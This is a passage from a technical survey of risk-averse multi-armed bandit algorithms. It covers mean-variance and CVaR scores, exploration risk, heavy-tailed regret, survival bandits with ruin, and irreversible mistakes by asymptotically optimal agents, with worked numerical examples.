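δσ²/(2α)

per unit of time, where δ is the discount rate and σ² the variance of the noise. If η is the cutoff belief for someone who can't learn, including this cost, then the cutoff with learning is

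(k − 1)η/(k − η), where k = ½[1 + √(1 + 8δσ²/D²)]

and D is the difference between the high and low rates. More ambiguity aversion raises η, which raises the cutoff. The table uses Pourbabaee's own illustrative values for the other parameters. The safe arm pays 0.2, the unknown arm pays 0 or 1 on average, δ is 0.9 and σ is 0.4.

| Ambiguity aversion | Cutoff without learning | Cutoff with learning | Cutoff with learning and an outside expert |
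|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| α = 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| α = 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The last column adds an expert who continuously supplies separate information that the chooser trusts about the unknown arm. This information helps the chooser but makes them less willing to play the unknown arm, because they can learn about it while playing the safe one. This happens even without ambiguity aversion. Pourbabaee finds that the expert is most valuable when the chooser would otherwise play the unknown arm without being very confident in it.

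The fixed penalty doesn't shrink as the chooser learns, because the doubt is about the noise in each new payoff, not the arm's average. The penalty is also proportional to the variance, so someone who fully trusted the noise distribution but subtracted δ/(2α) per unit of variance would have the same cutoff. We therefore can't tell from choices in this model whether a person dislikes unknown odds or dislikes variance. The model's result is consistent with Anderson (2012), which, according to *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026), showed that ambiguity aversion can reduce the value of experimentation.

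A chooser who is pessimistic about the odds can still find exploring worthwhile. Cohen and Treetanthiploet extend the Gittins index by replacing its ordinary average with a cautious one, such as the lowest average over a set of plausible odds. For example, the one-trial arm has an average payoff of −0.6 when its chance of being good is 0.2. If the chooser thinks the chance lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and uses a discount factor of 0.9, the arm's worst-case index is 0.05. That is far above −0.6, because the chooser can drop a bad arm after one round. With a discount factor of 0.1, the index falls to −0.78. The chooser values the arm above its average payoff of −0.6 only if the discount factor is greater than about 0.56.

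Chen and Urgun state a general theorem that such indices still give the best choice among several arms if adding a constant to every possible future value adds the same constant to the chooser's overall valuation. Planning for the worst case has this property, but the following example contradicts the theorem as stated.

Let the discount factor be 0.5. Arm A pays nothing on its first play. After that, it either pays 1 on every play or pays 1.8 once and then nothing. The chooser does not know which is more likely and plans for the worse. Arm B pays 0.52 once and then nothing. Arm A's index is 0.5, since the chooser would be indifferent between playing it and receiving 0.5 in every round. Arm B's index is 0.52, so a chooser who follows the index rule plays B first.

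1. Playing B first gives 0.52, followed by A. In the worst case, A pays 1.8 in the third round, which is worth 0.45 now, for a total of 0.97.
2. Playing A first gives a total of 1 if A then pays 1 for ever. If A pays 1.8 instead, the chooser can play B afterwards, for a total of 1.03. The worst case is 1.

The chooser should therefore start with A, although its index is lower. The worst form of A depends on whether the chooser can still play B afterwards, and this is why Cohen and Treetanthiploet use a looser definition of optimality.

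## Algorithms that must learn which option balances risk and reward best

Index rules start from stated beliefs about each arm, while upper confidence rules need only the results so far. Computer scientists have adapted upper confidence rules for risk-averse choosers by replacing an arm's average payoff with a score that also reflects how widely its payoffs vary. The algorithm then has to learn the variance or tails of each arm's payoffs as well as the mean. Switching between arms can also make the payoffs it receives more variable.

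On the second commuting route, 64 mornings are enough to estimate the average with a standard error of 1 minute. The true variance is 64, and if the payoffs are normally distributed, its estimate still has a standard error of about 11. At a penalty of 0.05 per unit of variance, this adds an error of more than half a minute to the route's score. The tail is even harder to estimate, because only about three of the 64 mornings fall in the worst twentieth. In the error bounds that Tan and colleagues collect, the number of plays that guarantees a given accuracy for CVaR grows with the inverse square of the tail's share, so the worst twentieth needs 100 times as many plays as the worst half.

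### The cost of switching

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, gave each arm the score

MV = σ² − ρμ

where ρ is the chooser's tolerance for risk. This ranks arms exactly as μ − aσ² does when a = 1/ρ, except that low scores are good. They applied the same formula to the algorithm itself, using the mean and variance of all the payoffs it receives in one run. Its regret per round is the amount by which this score exceeds the one that the best arm would have produced over the same rounds.

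With two arms, the regret per round is approximately

qΔ + q(1 − q)Γ²

where *q* is the share of rounds spent on the inferior arm, Δ is the gap between the arms' scores and Γ is the gap between their means. The first term is the cost of playing an inferior arm. Sani and colleagues call the second the exploration risk. It arises because the variance of a pooled set of payoffs includes the differences between the arms' means as well as the variance within each arm.

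A commuter with a penalty of 0.05, or ρ = 20, takes the second route on 25 of 250 mornings. The familiar route scores 4 − 20 × 20 = −396 and the second scores 64 − 20 × 22 = −376, so Δ is 20. The means differ by 2 minutes, so their squared difference is 4. Using the inferior route on those 25 mornings adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the regret per round, and exploration risk adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36.

The model of repeated gambles by Chen, Epstein and Zhang has no exploration risk, because it measures each payoff's deviation from the mean of the arm that produced it. In the example used to illustrate the model, the two arms have means of 3 and 2. Alternating between them gives a variance of 2.5 per round in that model but 2.75 under Sani and colleagues' score.

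Their main algorithm, MV-LCB, is an upper confidence rule turned upside down. It assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and plays the arm with the lowest value of

(estimated MV) − (5 + ρ)√(ln(1/δ)/(2s))

where *s* is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm. For a run of *n* rounds they set δ to 1/n². If one arm has a strictly better score than the others, their bound on the expected regret per round shrinks at a rate of about (ln n)²/n.

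This guarantee matters mainly for long runs. With ρ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the term subtracted for error is about 18.2/√s for an arm played s times. The scores of two arms with payoffs between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so this term is larger than any possible difference between them until the algorithm has played an arm 331 times.

### Two payoffs that never vary

MV-LCB fails in a simple case. Suppose ρ = 0, so that the chooser cares only about variance, and one arm always pays 0 while another always pays 1. Keeping to either arm would be optimal, because its payoffs have zero variance. But the arms' estimated scores are always equal, so MV-LCB plays whichever arm it has played less. It therefore keeps alternating between payoffs of 0 and 1, which gives a variance of one quarter.

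In general, the regret per round in this case is Γ²/4, however long the run lasts. The algorithm never plays an inferior arm, so all of this regret is exploration risk. Sani and colleagues point out that the same can happen at other values of ρ when two arms have equal scores but different means. For example, both commuting routes score −596 at ρ = 30, and alternating between them would permanently add 1 to the variance.

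Their second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this by playing all K arms equally often for a total of K(n/14)^(2/3) rounds, then playing only the arm with the best estimated score. With two arms and 14,000 rounds, it tries each arm 100 times before settling on one. If the two payoffs never vary, its exploration risk is 0.007Γ², about one thirty-fifth of the figure for MV-LCB. For any set of arms, the expected regret per round is at most 2K/n^(1/3). When one arm is clearly best, however, this guarantee is weaker than the one for MV-LCB.

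Sani and colleagues checked both results in simulations, averaging over 500 runs. They first gave MV-LCB two normal arms with means of 1.0 and 0.5 and variances of 0.05 and 0.25, with ρ = 0. Both parts of the regret fell towards zero as the run grew longer. Exploration risk was an important part of the regret, since an occasional play of the inferior arm adds about 0.20 through its higher variance and 0.25 through its different mean. They then searched a grid of means and variances for the arms that were worst for each algorithm at each horizon. The worst-case regret of ExpExp kept falling, while MV-LCB's levelled off.

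The score measures how much payoffs vary within a run, which may not be the risk the chooser cares about. If one arm always pays 0 and the other always pays 1, an algorithm that alternates between them has the highest possible variance within each run, but its total over *n* rounds is always *n*/2. An algorithm that picks one arm at random and keeps it has no variance within a run, but its total is either 0 or *n*. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, suggest that someone saving for retirement may care more about the final sum, whereas a doctor running a clinical trial may want to avoid large differences between patients. A risk-averse saver should therefore prefer the alternating algorithm.

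### How much regret is unavoidable

Sani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could beat ExpExp's worst-case rate. Vakili and Zhao proved that none can. They measure total regret over T rounds, so a per-round regret of 1/T^(1/3) becomes T^(2/3).

| Smallest possible growth of total regret | Indifferent to risk | Mean-variance score of the run |
|---|---|---|
| For a fixed set of arms | ln T | ln T |
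| For the worst arms at each horizon | √T | T^(2/3) |

The first column uses the ordinary regret in expected total payoff. The second scores an algorithm by the expected sum of squared deviations from the run's own average, minus ρ times the total payoff. Its regret is the difference between this score and the best score possible for someone who knows the odds and may switch arms.

The bound in the top right cell applies to algorithms that play inferior arms only rarely whatever the payoff distributions are, and Vakili and Zhao prove it for distributions that differ in a single parameter. It has almost the same form as the Lai-Robbins bound, with total regret of at least about

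Σ (Δ + Γ²) ln T / K

over the inferior arms, where K has the same meaning as in that bound. Each necessary trial costs Δ + Γ² instead of Δ alone. A version of MV-LCB achieves this logarithmic rate as long as one arm is strictly best.

The worst case differs more, and a rough calculation shows why. To distinguish two arms whose scores differ by Δ, an algorithm needs about 1/Δ² plays of the inferior one. For a chooser who is indifferent to risk, each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, so exploring adds about 1/Δ in total. Settling on the wrong arm for T rounds adds TΔ. The two amounts are equal when Δ is 1/√T, and each is then √T. Under the mean-variance score, each exploratory play also adds about Γ², which doesn't shrink when Δ does. Exploring therefore adds about 1/Δ², which equals TΔ when Δ is 1/T^(1/3), and each amount is then T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret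 is 10,000 under the mean-variance score, compared with 1,000 for the risk-indifferent chooser.

Vakili and Zhao let a chooser who knows the odds switch arms because switching can improve the score. In their two-round example, ρ = 1 and both arms have normal payoffs. Arm 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and arm 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.1. Lower scores are better, so arm 1, which scores 1, beats arm 2, which scores 1.1. Playing arm 1 twice gives an expected total of 1, but starting with arm 1 and moving to arm 2 only if the first payoff is 0.5 or more gives an expected total below 0.7.

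This comparison leaves out a better option, playing arm 2 twice, which gives a total of only 0.1 because two payoffs vary less around their own average than around the arm's true mean. The conclusion is still correct, since starting with arm 2 and switching to arm 1 after a payoff below 0.05 gives −0.12. The advantage of switching is small over a long horizon. Vakili and Zhao show that if one arm is strictly best, the total gain from switching never exceeds a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect the rates in the table.

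### Scoring the arms or scoring the run

Mean-variance is only one possible score. In *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) looked for results that apply across scores that depend on the distribution of payoffs received, regardless of their order. Examples are CVaR and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean (less a minimum target) by the standard deviation.

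An analyst can apply such a score in several ways, as the commuter's 250 mornings show:

- Score the 250 payoffs that the commuter actually received. The result depends partly on luck.
- Score a mixture of the two routes' true distributions, weighted 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The regret per round is then 2.36, including exploration risk. Cassel and colleagues call this the proxy regret.
- Score each route separately and average the results over the mornings. The regret is then only 2, because this method leaves out exploration risk.

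Scoring the payoffs actually received makes even short problems complicated. Suppose there are two rounds and the score is the CVaR over the worst half, which is simply the lower of the two payoffs. Arm A pays 3 or 9 with equal probability, and arm B pays 9 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. Playing A twice gives 4.5 on average and playing B twice gives 4.41. The best plan is to start with A, stay with it after a 3 and switch to B after a 9, which gives 4.65. After a 3, another play of A can't lower the score, but B might. After a 9, B has the better chance of matching it. (Cassel and colleagues say that the best first choice in a problem like this is the arm with the higher mean, but here that is B, at 6.3 against 6.)

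These complications matter less over a long horizon. Cassel and colleagues prove that always choosing one arm is asymptotically optimal if the score is continuous and a mixture of arms never scores higher than its best arm. Mean-variance, CVaR and the Sharpe ratio all have this property. Mixing adds the variance between the arms' means, which mean-variance penalizes. For CVaR, the average of the worst tenth of pooled payoffs can't exceed the average of the arms' own worst tenths, weighted by their shares.

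An algorithm can then look for a single best arm. U-UCB, a rule from Cassel and colleagues, scores each arm's past payoffs and adds a bonus that shrinks as the arm is played more. For CVaR, the bonus is larger than usual for arms with few plays, so the algorithm explores more at the start. If one arm is strictly best, the proxy regret per round falls as ln T/T. The regret on the payoffs actually received falls at the same rate if the score changes smoothly with the distribution. For CVaR, this requires payoffs near the tail's cut-off to be reasonably common. Otherwise the guarantee weakens to about 1/√T per round.

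### When a mixture of arms scores best

Among the known risk criteria, Cassel and colleagues found none for which a mixture of arms could beat the best arm in it. Tatlı and colleagues later found several by treating measures of spread as scores to maximize.

One of them is the Gini deviation, which is half the average difference between two payoffs drawn independently. For an arm that pays 1 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, it equals p(1 − p), so arms with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 score 0.24 and 0.09. Playing the first arm in 80 per cent of rounds and the second in 20 per cent gives an overall success rate of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, which has the highest possible score, 0.25. This mixture scores higher than either arm alone because the score peaks at a success rate between theirs.

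This chooser wants payoffs to vary, the opposite of what a risk-averse chooser wants. Someone who wanted a small Gini deviation would play the second arm in every round. So would someone who maximizes the average payoff minus a penalty on the Gini deviation, because a mixture's mean is the average of the arms' means, while its deviation is at least the average of their deviations. Tatlı and colleagues list a mixture as optimal for four measures, all of them measures of spread that their algorithms maximize. Their result is correct, but it doesn't give a risk-averse chooser who uses CVaR or mean-variance a reason to mix arms over a long horizon.

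The algorithm estimates each arm's whole distribution and compares mixtures on a grid to find the right proportions. It must also keep playing every arm in the mixture for a fixed share of the rounds, so the usual argument that a good algorithm rarely plays most arms does not apply.

Tatlı and colleagues designed two main algorithms for this:

- RS-ETC-M plays all arms equally often for an initial period, chooses the mixture with the highest estimated score, and then plays each arm until its share is right. To set the length of the initial period, it needs to know how much better the best mixture is than the next best on the grid.
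- RS-UCB-M doesn't need to know this. After a period of compulsory exploration, it calculates the highest score that each mixture could plausibly have and selects the mixture with the highest value. It then plays the arm that is furthest behind its target. For example, if the target is 80 and 20 per cent and the algorithm has played the arms 70 and 30 times, the first arm comes next.

If several mixtures look equally good, RS-UCB-M keeps the one it was already following, because switching between them would produce an average that might not be optimal. Finding the highest plausible score takes a lot of computation, so Tatlı and colleagues also provide a faster version that adds a simple bonus instead.

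They tested the two main algorithms on the example above, averaging over 1,000 trials. RS-UCB-M had lower regret at every horizon, although it had less information to start with. RS-ETC-M did worse because it played one arm more often during its initial period than the mixture required. In a further test with two to six arms and 300,000 rounds, RS-UCB-M again did better on average, and its advantage grew with the number of arms.

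### Thompson sampling with a risk score

Thompson sampling can also use a risk score, and it doesn't need a formula for the payoff distribution. Chang and Tan's version keeps a list of each arm's past payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and starts each list with an imaginary payoff of 1. Every round, it draws random weights for the payoffs on each list, scores each reweighted list and plays the arm with the highest score.

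Suppose an arm has given payoffs of 0.2 and 0.6, so its list is 1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is the mean minus the variance. With random weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the arm scores 0.37. With weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it scores 0.73. The scores vary less as the list grows, so the algorithm explores less. The imaginary payoff of 1 ensures that an arm with a poor start always has some chance of another trial.

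Chang and Tan could not prove that this algorithm was optimal. The list gains a new random weight with every play, and the error terms in their method grew too fast with the number of weights. Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, overcame this by grouping the payoffs into a fixed number of narrow bands, which only the proof uses. The resulting theorem covers scores such as CVaR, mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio. It states that over a long run of *n* rounds total regret is about

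Σ Δ ln n / K

over the inferior arms. K is now the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferior arm's distribution and any distribution that scores as well as the best arm. This matches the lower bound for any algorithm that does well on every problem, as the Lai-Robbins bound does for the mean. In simulations with two arms, 10,000 rounds and a CVaR score, the algorithm's regret stayed close to the bound, while a confidence-bound rule explored more than necessary.

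This kind of optimality ignores exploration risk, because Chang calculates regret by adding up the gaps between the arms' own scores. If two arms paid different fixed amounts and the score counted only variance, an algorithm that alternated between them forever would have no regret. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Vakili and Zhao's worst-case bound. It is most useful when each round affects a different person, or when variation between rounds doesn't matter.

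The theorem also excludes arms with point masses, such as those that pay either 1 or 0, which an earlier algorithm by Chang and Tan can handle. Another limitation is that computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Chang extends the theorem to payoffs without an upper limit, including normal ones, but the extension doesn't hold as stated. These payoffs have no maximum to put on each list, so this version starts with one real play of each arm. Chang tests it on two normal arms with means of 1.5 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 1, using the Sharpe ratio as the score. The better arm's first payoff is negative with a probability of about 7 per cent. When that happens, the arm's score stays negative however the algorithm weights this single payoff, while the other arm's score settles near 1. The algorithm may then never play the better arm again. Since this happens in a fixed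 share of runs, average regret must eventually grow in proportion to *n*, not its logarithm. More plays at the start would make the problem rarer but wouldn't remove it.

### Many similar arms and distorted probabilities

The algorithms described so far learn about each arm separately, which is impractical if the arms are, say, all possible doses of a drug. Kernel bandits assume that similar arms have similar mean payoffs, so each trial also provides information about nearby arms. A mathematical function called a kernel measures the similarity.

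In *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) combined this with cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people distort probabilities. In one example, a health policy either saves 200 lives for certain or has a 35 per cent chance of saving 600. The gamble saves 210 on average. With a typical weighting function, however, a probability of 0.35 counts as only about 0.30, so the gamble is worth about 182 lives, less than the certain 200. The same function exaggerates small probabilities, so rare disasters and windfalls count for more.

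The choice of score can change which arm is best. Dey and colleagues compared four scores on 100 arms, some of which had a higher mean than the rest but a small chance of a large loss. A safer arm scored best under prospect theory and mean-variance. The arms with the rare loss scored best under the plain average, and also under CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, because CVaR averaged the rare losses with ordinary bad outcomes. When some arms had a rare large gain instead, those arms scored best only under prospect theory.

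Their main theoretical result is that total regret under this score grows at the same rate as in the best comparable results for choosers who are indifferent to risk, apart from logarithmic factors. For many arms that vary smoothly, that rate is close to √T. For an infinite range of arms, one of the results also requires the score to vary smoothly between neighbouring arms. Like Chang, they calculate regret by adding up the gaps between the arms' own scores, so it doesn't include exploration risk.

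The result also assumes that the algorithm already knows how each arm's payoffs vary around their mean, and so in effect knows the risks. It then has to learn only the mean, and an error in the mean changes the score by at most twice that error.

If it has to learn them too, learning can be very slow, because the score is so sensitive to rare events. Tan and colleagues give the example of a weighting function that takes the square root of each probability. An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.0001 then scores 0.01, while an arm that gives the same reward with probability 0.0004 scores 0.02. But over 10,000 plays the first arm wins about once and the second about four times, so it takes a very long time to tell them apart.

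Dey and colleagues measured the loss in performance by comparing three algorithms over 30 trials each. One knew how payoffs varied around their means, one learned this while allowing for error in its estimates, and one acted on its best estimate alone.

| Average total regret | Knows the variation | Learns it, allowing for error | Acts on its best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare losses, 10,000 rounds | 33 | 681 | 5,355 |
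| Rare gains, 30,000 rounds | 50 | 98,458 | 204,225 |

The algorithm that allowed for error in its estimates found the best group of arms in every trial, while the one that acted on its best estimate found it in at most 20 per cent of trials in any test. Even so, having to learn the variation multiplied regret by about 20 when the rare events were losses and by almost 2,000 when they were gains.

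## Rare large losses and ruin caused by exploring

An algorithm can have low average regret and still do very badly in a few runs. Fan and Glynn (2021) found in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that this is a general weakness of algorithms that reach the Lai-Robbins bound, the lowest possible average regret over a long horizon. These algorithms explore just enough to do well on average, so they recover slowly from an unlucky start.

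### Why a few bad draws can cost so much

Suppose that one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.7, and that both otherwise pay nothing. KL-UCB, an upper confidence rule that reaches the Lai-Robbins bound, scores each arm by the highest success probability that is still plausible and plays the arm with the highest score. In a slightly simplified version, a probability *q* is still plausible in round *t*, after *n* plays that all failed, if

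(1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 1/t

If the better arm fails on all its early plays, its score soon drops below the other arm's, which is roughly 0.7. The better arm's score then rises slowly as *t* grows. The algorithm returns to the better arm at about round 40 after three failures, round 410 after five, round 4,600 after seven and round 15,000 after eight. Eight failures at the start therefore lead to a regret of about 1,500 over the first 15,000 rounds, whereas the Lai-Robbins formula gives an average of about 34. The chance of eight failures is 0.2⁸, or 1 in 390,625.

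The opposite mistake, overestimating the worse arm after a lucky start, corrects itself because the algorithm keeps playing that arm and its average soon falls to its true level. To cause a large regret, the worse arm's luck would have to last for a number of plays proportional to the horizon T. Bad luck on the better arm has to last only for a number of plays proportional to ln T, because the algorithm then stops playing that arm. Fan and Glynn proved that on runs with very large regret, the worse arms' averages are close to their true means, so the error must be in the estimate of the best arm.

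For many kinds of continuous payoffs, including normal ones, they found that

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for values of *x* up to a fixed fraction of T. A regret ten times as large is thus roughly a tenth as likely, which makes the tail of the distribution very heavy. The approximation holds on a logarithmic scale, so it ignores constants and can't give exact chances. For arms that pay 1 or 0 the tail is somewhat thinner, because a draw can't be worse than 0. In the example the chance falls roughly as 1/x^1.34, and the power approaches 1 as the two success rates get closer.

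Runs with regret proportional to T hardly affect the average regret, because they occur with probability about 1/T and so add only a constant to it. They matter much more to someone who minds large regrets disproportionately, because they make the average squared regret grow at least roughly in proportion to T, while the square of the average regret grows only as (ln T)².

How bad these runs are also depends on what the chooser cares about. The unlucky run above still earns about 10,500 instead of 12,000. Someone who judges the total payoff may find that tolerable, but it's a serious failure for someone who has to justify the choice of arm. Chance variation in the better arm's payoffs would almost never cause a shortfall this large, because the total from 15,000 plays of that arm has a standard deviation of only 49.

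### When the algorithm's assumptions are slightly wrong

The chance of 1 in 390,625 assumes that successive results are independent. If a failure on the better arm is instead followed by another failure half the time, while the overall success rate stays at 0.8, the chance of eight failures at the start rises to 0.2 × 0.5⁷, or 1 in 640. Fan and Glynn calculate that with this dependence the chance of a regret above *x* falls only as about 1/x^0.58. Average regret then grows as a power of T, rather than logarithmically as the algorithm was designed to ensure.

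Underestimating the variance has a similar effect. If payoffs are normal and their true variance is twice what the algorithm assumes, the chance of regret proportional to T falls only as about 1/√T, and average regret grows at least roughly as √T. This matters more in practice than the tail under ideal conditions, because few users of these algorithms know the variance exactly or can be sure that results are independent.

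### The price of a thinner tail

As a remedy, Fan and Glynn propose multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b. In the example, this means replacing 1/t with 1/t^(1+b) in the test of plausibility. The chance of a regret above *x* then falls at least as fast as about 1/x^(1+b). With b = 1, the algorithm returns to the better arm at about round 120 after eight failures, and it takes sixteen failures to keep it away until round 15,000. The chance of sixteen failures is 1 in 150 billion if results are independent and 1 in 163,840 with the dependence described above.

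Average regret also rises by the factor 1 + b, in this case from about 34 to 68. Fan and Glynn proved that this increase is unavoidable for any algorithm that achieves the thinner tail on every problem of the same kind. The algorithm also still works well despite some errors in its assumptions. For example, with b = 1 and normal payoffs, average regret still grows only logarithmically if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

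A much thinner tail requires giving up logarithmic regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, call a tail light if the chance of a regret proportional to T falls exponentially in some power of T. They prove that no algorithm can have a light tail if its average regret on every fixed set of arms grows more slowly than any power of T. But an algorithm can have a light tail and still achieve the best worst-case guarantee, an average regret of about √T on the hardest problems.

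Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, then worked out which combinations are possible. If average regret on a fixed set of arms grows as T^β, the chance of a regret proportional to T can fall as fast as exp(−T^β), but no faster. Together with Fan and Glynn's results for normal payoffs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, this gives the following options:

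| Average regret on a fixed set of arms | Chance of a regret proportional to T |
|---|---|
| The Lai-Robbins minimum | 1/T |
| 1 + b times that minimum | 1/T^(1+b) |
| T^(1/4) | exp(−T^(1/4)) |
| √T | exp(−√T) |

The approach in the last row does poorly on easy problems. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while ln T is about 14. Doubling the exploration seems better for a chooser who is fairly sure of the model.

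If average regret on the hardest problems is about √T, the worst-case chance of a regret above *x* can't fall faster than about exp(−x/√T), however much the chooser explores on easier problems.

Knowing the horizon T also makes large regrets less likely, even those well below T. On a fixed set of arms, the chance of a regret above *x* can fall as fast as exp(−T^β) if the algorithm knows T, but only as fast as exp(−x^β) if it doesn't. With β = ½, a million rounds and a regret of 10,000, the exponents are about −1,000 and −100. An algorithm that doesn't know T has to keep its regret low whenever the game might stop, so it can't explore as much early on.

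The 2023 algorithm plays all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once it looks clearly worse than another. The algorithm's allowance for error is the smaller of two amounts, one shrinking as 1/√n and the other as 1/n, where n is the number of plays. Early on, the allowance is wider than in standard rules, so a short run of bad luck doesn't eliminate the best arm. Later the allowance shrinks quickly, and the algorithm spends less time on inferior arms. When β is above zero, misjudging the variance changes only the constants in these results.

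A person who fears a large regret may therefore need to explore more than someone who cares only about the average. In the earlier single-trial example, caution favored exploring less, because the familiar arm was completely safe and the trial would probably lose money. Here an extra play of the worse arm lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, and the danger comes from settling on an arm too soon.

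### Losses that end the game

Extra exploration is harder to recommend when a run of small losses can stop the chooser from playing again. Ruin is possible even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a gambler has a capital of 3 and stakes 1 in every round on an arm that wins 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses the stake. The gambler gains 0.2 per round on average and knows the odds. Let ρ be the chance that the capital ever falls to 1 below its present level. Either the next round is a loss, or it is a win and the capital must later fall by 2, so

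ρ = 0.4 + 0.6ρ²

The relevant solution is ρ = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Ruin requires the capital to fall by 1 three times, which has probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30. More than half of these ruins happen within the first nine rounds. Halving the stake makes the capital worth six stakes and cuts the probability of ruin to about 0.09.

Filipo Perotto and co-authors added learning to this problem in *Open Problem* (2019), which introduced the survival bandit. The chooser starts with capital that rises and falls with the payoffs, and must collect as much as possible while keeping the chance of ruin low. They asked how to define regret with two aims, whether existing results on budgets or risk aversion could solve the problem, and what the best strategy is.

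Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, answered much of this. In their version, play stops when the capital reaches zero or after T rounds. One of their examples is a medical trial that an ethics committee would halt if the total effect on patients fell below a set level. Over a long horizon, the expected total payoff is approximately

(chance of survival) × (expected total payoff if ruin were impossible)

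A higher chance of ruin therefore reduces expected total reward by an amount proportional to T, which later learning can't recover. In ordinary bandit problems, a good algorithm's regret per round falls to zero on every set of arms. But Riou and colleagues proved that when ruin is possible, every algorithm has some set of arms on which another algorithm earns more by an amount proportional to T.

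A capital of 3 and two arms are enough to see why. Suppose one arm wins with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the gambler doesn't know which is which. The gambler can reserve part of the capital for each arm and abandon an arm once it has used up its share. Ruin then happens only if both arms exhaust their shares. The worse arm is certain to do so eventually, so the chance of ruin depends on the share reserved for the better arm:

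| Capital reserved for A and B | Chance of ruin if A is better | Chance of ruin if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 0.30 |

No row is best in both columns. If the gambler considers A and B equally likely to be better, dividing the capital gives a chance of ruin of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for putting everything on one arm. For a gambler who guesses the better arm correctly, however, hedging by reserving 2 units for that arm raises the chance of ruin from 0.30 to 0.44 and lowers average winnings over 10,000 rounds by about 300.

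Riou and colleagues proved that, for payoffs of −1, 0 or 1, any algorithm with a lower chance of ruin than dividing the capital in this way on some sets of arms must have a higher chance on others. They call the strategies that divide capital this way EXPLOIT. All strategies with the same division have the same chance of ruin, however they choose among the arms that still have capital. If the capital divides equally, one of these strategies is to always play the arm with the highest total payoff so far.

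### When to start exploring

EXPLOIT strategies are good at avoiding ruin but can earn too little, because a good arm that exhausts its share early may never be tried again. Riou and colleagues' second algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, starts cautiously and then gives the arms new and larger shares each time the capital passes another multiple of *n*B², where B is the starting capital and *n* is a number chosen in advance. With B = 9 and *n* = 10, this first happens at a capital of 810. By then, the capital is large enough that exploring adds only a tiny chance of ruin.

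The delay is particularly valuable when the safest arm isn't the one with the highest mean. In their main simulation, the starting capital was 9 and there were three arms:

| Arm | Chance of losing 1 | Chance of winning 1 | Mean | Chance of ruin if played alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1 |

Someone who knew the odds would build up capital with arm 2 and then move to arm 1. Over 200 runs of up to 20,000 rounds, a form of Thompson sampling went broke in 30 per cent of runs, a standard upper confidence rule in 10 per cent, an EXPLOIT strategy in 5.5 per cent, and EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE in between 4.5 and 8 per cent, depending on *n*. With 3 units reserved for each arm, the theoretical figure for EXPLOIT is 6.4 per cent, so the differences among the EXPLOIT and EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE results could easily be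 due to chance, but the poor performance of Thompson sampling could not.

If *n* is set to ln *T*, no other algorithm does at least as well as EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE on every set of arms and better on some. Riou and colleagues prove this for payoffs of −1, 0 or 1 and conjecture that it extends to other payoffs. Setting *n* this way requires knowing the horizon *T*, and they conjecture that no algorithm can match this result without knowing *T*.

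The best time to explore therefore depends on whether the chooser is trying to avoid ruin or regret. Simchi-Levi and co-authors designed algorithms that do most of their exploring early, but a chooser with little capital should start with options that seem good and explore once it has enough capital to absorb a loss.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A gambler gets some warning of ruin, because the game doesn't end until their capital runs out. In more general problems, a single action can cause permanent harm, and earlier payoffs may not reveal the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents (any person or program that acts and observes the results) in environments where actions can change everything that follows.

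Cohen and colleagues call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its prospects approach the best it can still achieve from its current position. This standard is undemanding, since even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it if nothing it could do from there would be better. Even so, they proved that such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", provided that its environment never offers a way to obtain almost perfect rewards forever. An incapacitated agent can no longer reach any situation in which it could destroy itself, which for most agents in the real world would be a severe loss of ability.

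The proof has two steps:

1. However often a course of action has failed, the next attempt might be the one that brings perfect rewards for ever. Some computable environment works that way and fits everything the agent has seen. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment therefore has to keep trying everything, including long sequences of actions, infinitely often.
2. If one of those courses of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts make destruction certain. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, 37 per cent of agents survive 1,000 attempts, and about 1 in 22,000 survive 10,000.

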